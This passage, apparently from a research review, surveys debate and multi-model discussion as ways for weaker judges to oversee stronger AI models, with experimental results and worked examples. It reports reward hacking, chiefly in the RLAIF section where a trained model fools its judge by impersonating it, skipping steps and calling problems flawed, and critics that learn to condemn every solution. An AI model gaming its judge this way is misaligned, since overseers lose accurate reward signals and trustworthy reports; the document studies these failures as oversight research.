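The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it reads the solution alone. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at solving problems, with 60% to 74% of problems solved and scores of 76% to 91% as a checker, but that isn't enough. In the three successful pairs, the critic was also clearly better than the judge, but the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was ahead by only 0.7 points.

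The judge must also check what the critic says, not just summarize it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In full debates, judges in the successful pairs had done so in at least 91% of these verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic also commented on the solution, these two judges often just reported what each side had said.

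The first part of the condition is close to common sense, since a second opinion from someone no better than you shouldn't help much. The evidence for the second part is weaker. Both parts failed in the same two pairs, so the results don't show whether a judge that checks would have gained anything from a poor critic, or whether one that doesn't check would have gained anything from a good critic. The models in the successful pairs were also generally stronger. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a hypothesis that fits five pairs.

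Their later figures make it less clear that the successful judges were checking the critic's view. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" what the critic said.

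Judges in the successful pairs also scored within three points of their critics, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion as the verdict with almost no loss in score. The judge is worth having only if the critic might lie, and this critic could choose whichever side it believed. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 called the procedure a "scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use an honest second opinion from a stronger model, but it doesn't test whether the judge can resist a dishonest one.

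Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs from the May paper, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time. This is consistent with the theorems, in which more moves let a judge settle harder problems, because the errors here could often be shown with one counterexample. A program is faulty if it fails on one input, and a puzzle rule is wrong if one grid breaks it. The judge can check either without hearing a reply. Questions that can't be settled by a single counterexample would be a better test of rebuttals.

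### Experts who resolve their disagreement

If an opponent mainly contributes a second opinion, the models might do better by exchanging information than by trying to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drawing on how mediators help people settle disputes. Their procedure starts with two expert models that have independently given different answers.

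1. Each expert reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
2. Each reconsiders, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. They repeat this for up to five turns, stopping early if they agree.
4. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The comparison was a debate in which neither expert could change its answer. Jiang and colleagues used 620 hard multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level or above, on which exactly one of the two experts was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

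| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *The better expert's own accuracy* | *64.4%* | *64.9%* | *64.6%* |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. But debate was a weak baseline. It scored slightly below the 50% expected from choosing between the two experts' answers at random, since one expert was always right. Judges also did better than in debate when they read two separate arguments from experts who never interacted.

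Always trusting the better expert would also have beaten the new procedure on average. The procedure scored 2.7 points higher than the better expert with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it scored about eight points lower than Claude alone. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rarely had to settle a disagreement, because the experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. It accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge didn't catch the error. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution did about three points worse than debate on average.

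Jiang and colleagues attribute the successes to experts whose confidence matched their accuracy. They scored this by the squared difference between an expert's stated confidence and the outcome, counting "high" as 0.75. An expert that always said "high" would score about 0.06 when it ended a turn with the right answer and 0.56 when it ended with the wrong one. The actual averages were 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones. The experts seem to have been highly confident nearly all the time, so their confidence can't have been much help in judging who was right.

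The procedure assumes that both experts are honestly looking for the answer. Jiang and colleagues say that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they didn't test this, and it seems unlikely. In a debate, the judge at least hears an objection to a false answer, whereas in this procedure the judge hears none if a dishonest expert persuades the honest one to agree.

### Wider gaps

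All these experiments used models that already exist, and the judge was rarely far behind the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Its ratings follow the Elo system used in chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins is

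1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, this is 1 ÷ 1.1, so people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then rated each model separately on how well it judged debates and how well it misled judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better at judging but no better at misleading judges. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, while on a fourth neither skill changed much with capability. If this pattern holds generally, a weaker judge will make more mistakes, but making the debaters stronger won't add to them.

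From these ratings, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the general gap is 400 points. This estimate allows for a chain of intermediate models, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer once it is trusted. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time give about 52% overall.

At a 400-point gap, judging by debate is 1.7 percentage points more accurate than picking a debater at random, and this advantage shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Debate's estimated success rate is still far higher than the 9% to 14% for the study's other three kinds of oversight, such as spotting hidden sabotage in code. But picking a debater at random is right 50% of the time, while random guessing almost never succeeds in the other three.

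The estimate is also an extrapolation from little data. Each set had only 20 questions, and the largest gap between any two of the 13 models in the debate tests was 274 points. The debaters also had no training in this game.

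## Does discussion among several models beat a simple vote?

Some methods called "debate" have no judge. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The theorems about debate don't apply here, because without a verifier there is no soundness guarantee. If every model accepts the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. Evidence for discussion therefore has to come from experiments, and the fair comparison is with models that answer separately and vote, using the same amount of compute.

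### Early results and a scoring problem

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Copies of the model behind ChatGPT answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and wrote updated ones. In one example, two copies had to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy got the right answer, 595. The other misread the problem, tried some numbers and settled on 225. After reading the correct solution, it corrected the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, which gave 560. After another exchange, it also answered 595.

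Three copies of a model solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems in a two-round discussion, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single answer. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%, each uncertain by about four points. The group sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy started out wrong, which a vote on the first answers cannot do. The comparison was uneven, though, because the discussion produced at least six answers and the vote used only three.

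A scoring problem may also have contributed to the original gain. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran discussions with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. When they extracted the final answers with the 2023 method, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. The old method had missed many correct answers, which lowered the vote's score more. Because the rerun used a different model, it doesn't show how much of the original gain came from scoring.

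### Why a vote helps

In self-consistency, one model answers a question several times independently and the most common answer wins. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of nine samples is right if at least five of them are, and the probability of this is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 9,

which is about 73%. With 21 samples it would be 83%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of nine is right just 27% of the time.

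With more than two options, a vote over enough samples will pick the right answer if that answer is more likely than each wrong answer, even when it gets less than half the votes.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the case for voting to the Condorcet jury theorem, which requires voters to make independent errors, but samples from one model often share a misconception. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 25% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over nine samples gets nearly all of the first half right but only 5% of the second, so its average is 52%, which is worse than taking a single answer.

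Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for the cost of correlation. If every pair among *N* equally noisy estimates has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine estimates and ρ = 0.5, this is 1.8, and no number of further estimates raises it above 2. The formula describes averages of numbers, so it's only a rough guide to votes.

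### Why discussion might add nothing

Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why discussion might not improve on a vote. Their mathematical model works like drawing marbles from a bag. Suppose each of five identical language models has a bag with six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one. To answer, a model draws a marble and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching marble to its bag for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the bag ends up with nine right marbles out of 15, which is still 60%.

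By chance, a round may produce four right answers, which raises the share to 67%, or only two, which lowers it to 53%, but on average the share doesn't change. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. If *p*ₜ is a model's belief in the right answer after round *t*, its expected value, given everything up to the previous round, is *p*ₜ₋₁.

The exchange can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% after it, because all five bags have shifted in the same direction. If the models continued the exchange until they always agreed, the vote would be no better than a single answer.

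The proof assumes that each model's belief equals the average belief of the models it reads. This holds for identical models that all read one another, but it can fail when each reads only its neighbors in a line or a ring. The proof also assumes that every answer counts equally, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Discussion is supposed to let models notice errors in one another's solutions, such as arithmetic slips, but models in this theory can't do that. The theorem therefore explains why discussion would fail if models only counted answers, but it can't show that real models behave this way.

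If models can tell good arguments from bad ones, their beliefs should drift towards the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the same theory and shows that expected belief in the right answer rises if training makes the critique favor right answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale theorem alongside a 2025 theorem that discussion can beat the vote under extra conditions. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a model learns from reading the discussion.

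Choi and colleagues also measured the individual models' accuracy over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was flat on four of the seven question sets and fell on the other three, most of all on formal logic, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Averaged over all seven sets, a vote on the first answers was more accurate than the best form of discussion, by 76.9% to 73.8% with Qwen and by 72.4% to 69.9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

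### Comparisons at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, most of them small. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers. For comparison, the same model answered each question nine times independently, and the most common answer became the final one.

| Questions | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
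|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Discussion and the vote differed significantly only on common sense, where the vote did better. Discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because the copies had to read one another's answers. For the same number of tokens, the vote could have used about 30 samples.

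A technical fault at first made discussion look worse. Some discussions were too long for the models to take in, so the models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, discussion trailed by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed the fault and by 0.06 points afterwards. Other studies may have underrated discussion for the same reason.

The copies switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so their accuracy rose, contrary to the martingale theory. But a model can improve just by adopting the majority's answer, if the majority is right more often than it is. A simple vote gives the same improvement without the models having to read one another's answers.

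*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of systems in which models communicate, including through discussion. In 123 comparisons such a system beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote. Across 474 comparisons with a vote or a baseline of matched cost, the systems averaged 4.2 points lower. In the comparisons that controlled some resource, such as tokens or the number of steps, they averaged 1.2 points lower.

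One of the nine studies had a positive average (2 points), but it contributed only two comparisons, which used similar amounts of compute. Six of the nine were skeptical audits, so the totals don't show how often communication helps in general.

The same paper reports a new test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. The models answered 56.7% correctly with discussion and 58.1% with voting, using the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 points in favor of discussion, so discussion may still have a small benefit.

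### Agreement on wrong answers

In that test, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions after discussion, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent samples.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied this conformity by testing three small models on two sets of hard questions, in teams of ten copies of the same model. In the baseline, ten copies revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's and then voted, so the comparison was not with a plain vote. Discussion scored lower than this baseline in all six pairings of model and question set, by 1.7 to 27.6 points, though the differences for Llama were not significant. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

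In five of the six pairings, copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 58% to 86% of the time. That isn't a mistake when the common answer is right, so it is more informative to look at how often copies abandoned right answers. They did so 7% to 21% of the time in five pairings and 70% of the time in the sixth, Ministral 3 8B on hard math problems. At least one copy of Ministral had the right answer to 53% of these problems, but the team got only 20.7% right. Formatting failures may explain some of this drop, because the experiment limited these answers to 350 tokens, and the same limit had often stopped Ministral from following the required format on the other question set.

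A simple formula from the PACE paper shows when a round of discussion makes individual models more accurate. Let *a* be the chance that a model with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and *b* the chance that a model with the right answer abandons it. If these rates are constant, accuracy rises only when it is currently below

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

For Qwen2.5-7B on the hard math problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured *a* = 18.8% and *b* = 6.9%, so the threshold is 73%. For Ministral, *a* = 10.7% and *b* = 70.0%, so the threshold is 13%. Both models answered about a quarter of these problems correctly on their own, which is below Qwen's threshold and above Ministral's, so the formula predicts that discussion would help Qwen's copies and hurt Ministral's. But even Qwen's copies did at least as well when each revised its answer alone.

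### Which questions gain

If discussion helps on some questions and hurts on others, a developer could try to use it only where it helps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for such questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. They compared a vote among three answers with a discussion between two copies of the model, in which a moderator gave the final answer. On 300 questions that require combining several facts, discussion scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3% with Llama, but with Ministral discussion scored 47.0% and the vote 49.0%.

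The results for Llama depended on how far the three votes had agreed.

| First three answers | Questions | Wrong votes that discussion fixed | Right votes that discussion spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Discussion had a clear net benefit only when all three answers differed, leaving no majority. The vote was right on just 16% of those questions, so there were few correct answers for discussion to spoil. The pattern was weaker for Ministral, where discussion fixed 14 answers on such questions and spoiled 9.

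A rule that uses discussion only in those cases scored 1.3 points above the better fixed method for Llama and 1.7 points above it for Ministral, but neither gain was significant. The rule also misses most of the possible benefit. For Llama, 31 of the 47 answers that discussion corrected were on questions where at least two of the votes agreed, and nothing in the votes distinguished these questions from those where discussion would make a correct answer wrong.

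Even discussion's overall lead over the vote with Llama is hard to interpret, because discussion typically used 518 tokens and the vote 26, though both were allowed up to 960. On grade-school math, discussion was much less accurate than the vote with Llama (60.7% against 83.3%). It was more accurate than the vote with Ministral (79.3% against 74.7%), but a single Ministral answer was more accurate than either (90.7%).

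### When an exchange adds something

Discussion beats a vote only if it corrects more of the vote's wrong answers than it changes from right to wrong. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide questions into those the vote gets right, those where only a minority of models has the right answer, and those where no model has it. Suppose these groups contain 70, 15 and 15 questions out of 100. If discussion corrects six answers in the second group and one in the third, but makes four in the first group wrong, it gets three more questions right than the vote. If it makes eight wrong instead of four, it gets one fewer right than the vote.

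Zhao and colleagues also report one of the better results for ordinary discussion. Four copies of Qwen3-4B in discussion averaged 74.8% over eight question sets, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from discussion, so the benefit may depend on how well a model recognizes a right answer.

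Using different models makes it more likely that at least one of them has the right answer. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But most of the benefit of mixing models comes without discussion. Eighty mixed teams of three averaged 88.4% after discussion, and 89.4% when the same models gave nine separate answers and voted. Discussion significantly beat the vote in only one configuration, where teams of five drawn from four models answered academic questions, and with so many comparisons, that 2.8-point gain could be chance.

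Almost all the improvement from discussion came from the first exchange. Ten mixed teams averaged 84.6% accuracy before the models read one another's answers and 87.2% after they had done so once. Further rounds added nothing and mostly repeated alternatives the models had already seen.

Which answers the models read may therefore matter more than how long the discussion lasts. Nguyen and colleagues used another model to select answers that disagreed with one another and with the majority, and passed on only those. Averaged over six question sets, this scored higher than a vote for all four models tested, with gains of 1.1 to 5.9 points. Ordinary discussion scored higher than a vote for two of the four. The selection method still needs to be compared with a vote that uses as many tokens.

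Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, instead start the discussion with as many different answers as possible. Separately, they train models to state their confidence and take one another's into account. They report that these changes beat both ordinary discussion and a vote on six question sets. Their proof that varied starting answers help assumes that discussions starting with more distinct answers succeed at least as often, which is much of what the proof needs to show.

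In theory, discussion has a bigger advantage over voting when each model has different evidence. The PACE paper tests this with five models choosing among four candidates. All five see the same four facts, which favor a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further facts that favor the right one. A vote can't combine these facts, and voting over 30 separate answers picked the right candidate only 1% of the time. Discussion with about the same compute was right 18.2% of the time. That is still worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and a single model that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. Only 6% of the discussions had every model mention both of its extra facts. When the evidence fits into one prompt, giving all of it to one model is much better.

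When all the models have the same evidence, discussion is most likely to help if one model has made an error that another can recognize. The gem problem is a good example because a reader can check each step of the correct solution against the question. If the models share a misconception, reading more answers that contain it only makes them more confident. A sensible default is to collect separate answers from different models and vote, then try one round of discussion if no answer has a majority and the models can check one another's reasoning.

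## Does training models to win debates make their answers more accurate?

The experiments described so far did not train the debaters on whether they won or lost. Testing debate as a training method requires measuring how accurate the models' answers are after training, and nearly all the direct evidence on this comes from 2026.

### Self-play

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on math problems through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. The model played both roles in the debate, using a different prompt for each.

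1. As the proposer, the model reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
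5. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so each role gains only what the other loses. Training never changes the judge. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure accuracy and don't give them to the judge or the training algorithm.

To find out which moves work, the algorithm compares alternatives at the same point in a debate. It picks one turn at random, has the model write everything before that turn once, and then has it write several versions of that turn. If it picks the critic's turn, the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and training makes the ones that sway the judge more likely.

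The natural baseline is ordinary RLAIF, which has no critic. With either method, users get only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic's only purpose is to make the reward more accurate.

### Early experiments measured the judge

The first two attempts used the hidden-passage questions from the experiments with people. The researchers assigned each debater one of two answers to defend. Since the debaters gave no answers of their own, these experiments could measure only judge accuracy.

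In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model to argue for each answer without seeing the opposing argument. The debaters became more persuasive, but their skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but Anthropic was also training the judge on correct answers, so the gain doesn't show that better debaters help an unchanged judge. A second judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, which suggests the first judge had learned to make better use of the arguments.

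In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on human verdicts. On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate existing transcripts. Training consultants in the same way made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy.

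Arnesen and colleagues also compared several ways of presenting the arguments, averaging over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant came from judges hearing both sides. Replies seem to have contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply.

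Having an opponent did seem to affect what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before this stage of training. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. Debaters that persuaded the training judge also tended to persuade GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. This was much less true of consultants, which had probably learned some of the training judge's quirks.

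*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) left the models unchanged and improved their prompts over 20 rounds of selection. On new questions, the judge was at least as accurate with prompts selected for winning debates as with prompts selected for helping it find the truth. Accuracy also dropped less between the training questions and new ones with the prompts selected for winning. Some training sets had only three to ten questions, so this is weak evidence about full training.

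### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a smaller 2026 experiment in which the proposer also chose its own answer. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though not as accurate as when the reward was based on the correct answers.

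When the judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

The answers improved, but in debates with four turns, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes the critic agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

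This is the pattern of run A in the invented figures at the start of this report. It can happen because the algorithm compares a proposer's attempts at the same problem with one another, so a right answer only has to earn more than a wrong one. Suppose half the attempts are right, and the judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55, and a right answer earns 0.25 more than that on average. Later, under constant attack from the critic, the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward falls to 0.125, and a right answer earns 0.075 more than that on average. The training signal is weaker but still favors right answers. If the critic could make the judge reject everything, no signal would remain, and a developer has no guarantee that this won't happen.

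The gain in answer accuracy is only a promising sign. Each curve came from a single training run, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also capped each turn at 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect the cap was necessary because the model could solve nearly all the problems without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within the cap.

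### Selection as a cheap stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, and their results can depend on technical settings unrelated to debate. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment instead tested debate by selecting among outputs from models it didn't train. The method nests one best-of-N selection inside another.

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
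3. For every pair, a weaker judge gives the probability that the solution is right.
4. Each solution gets a score based on how it fares against its critiques, and the procedure favors solutions with high scores.

The invented example below has two solutions with three critiques each.

| Solution | Judge's score without a critic | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
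| Right | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Wrong but well written | 0.90 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Adding a critic changes the selection from the wrong solution to the right one, because one critique exposed the flaw in the wrong solution. Using the average score simulates an untrained critic, while leaning towards the lowest score simulates one that has learned to be as damaging as possible.

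The researchers can set how strongly each side selects. When a side takes the best of *n* random draws from a pool of 50, the chance that it ends up with the item of rank *r*, where 50 is the best, is

(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

More draws represent more training. The best item's chance of being drawn is 2% with one draw, the same as any other item's, and 18% with ten.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer in a single word. The main test used 28 problems that Sonnet each solved in at most 60% of attempts, including programming tasks, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean.

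Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming tasks, the same selection led to judge hacking, in which approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this and raised accuracy. A critic also helped on the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs while making the judge more likely to approve them.

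Debate also uses more computation than producing a single solution. When the proposer could spend as many tokens thinking as a full debate used, it still did worse than debate on the programs and puzzles, but better on the Lean proofs. Grading Lean proofs doesn't require a debate, because a program can check them.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive because the experiment used few problems and the estimates became noisier as the selection narrowed to a handful of critiques. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming tasks, usually by giving a specific input on which the program failed.

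One such task asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a center with two outer points, this formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic tried this case, also calculated 6 and reported no error there, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In another, the critic calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first outer point and then four on average to reach the other. The formula was wrong, but the judge didn't notice that the critic's answer of 4 was wrong too. A critic could similarly discredit a correct program by making up a counterexample.

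The null result also doesn't mean that a single ordinary critique is enough, because the untrained critic's score is an average over many critiques. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critiques had very little. Selection can also pick only from critiques the model already writes, whereas in real training the model can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others.

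### Training against a weaker Gemini judge

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence so far on real training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it.

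| What determines the reward | Peak accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

RLAIF scored 72.6. Knowing the correct answers raised the score to 77.3, a gain of 4.7 points. Debate reached 74.7 without them, a gain of 2.1 points, or about 45% as much.

That percentage is very uncertain. A calculation from the published intervals gives a range from about a sixth to three quarters of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals are too narrow because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers also used the same data to find each run's peak and to measure it. Debate stayed near its best for longer, so it had more chances of a lucky high point.

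How accuracy changed after the peak matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy. Under RLAIF, accuracy soon began to fall while the judge's approval continued to rise, whereas under debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Without the correct answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so with RLAIF they would probably stop training too early or too late. Comparing peaks therefore overstates the accuracy RLAIF would likely reach in practice.

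To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose the judge accepts *a* right answers and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong answers and *d* right ones. The MCC is

(*ab* − *cd*) ÷ √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

These invented figures, out of 100 answers, show what reward hacking looks like.

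| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted / rejected | 60 / 10 | 65 / 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted / rejected | 8 / 22 | 28 / 6 |
| Judge's approval | 68% | 93% |
| Answer accuracy | 70% | 66% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Without an answer key, researchers can see only the judge's approval, which makes the training look very successful. In the real experiment, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily under reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

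In the RLAIF transcripts, the model fooled the judge by writing comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, adopting an authoritative tone, skipping steps and declaring problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When training included a critic, the proposer didn't show the same hacking late in the run, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

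Tricks like these also carry over easily to new problems. When the correct answers determined the reward, the model scored much higher on training problems than on test problems. When a judge determined it, the gap was much smaller, and it grew less when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A small gap, like the one Reedi and colleagues found, is therefore not always a good sign, because a model may have learned tricks that work on the judge across problems but don't make its answers more accurate.

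Two attempts to stop the hacking without a critic made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned more quickly to fool it. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Short steps were apparently not enough without a critic to point the judge to the bad one.

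Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes it mentioned the instruction in its visible solution. During training it stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the usual prompt. This also happened under RLAIF, but debate reached higher peak accuracy and kept the judge more reliable. This is a mild test, because a model can drop an instruction more easily than a goal it has learned.

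### What a rebuttal adds

In the main experiment, the judge could often solve the problems itself. To see what happens when it can't, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. This judge was much easier to fool. Its verdicts were least reliable under RLAIF, more reliable with a critic, and most reliable when the proposer could also answer the critic. Answer accuracy followed the same order.

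With a rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with only a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may therefore matter more than how good it is at the start. With the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help in preliminary tests, probably because the critic alone already kept that judge reliable.

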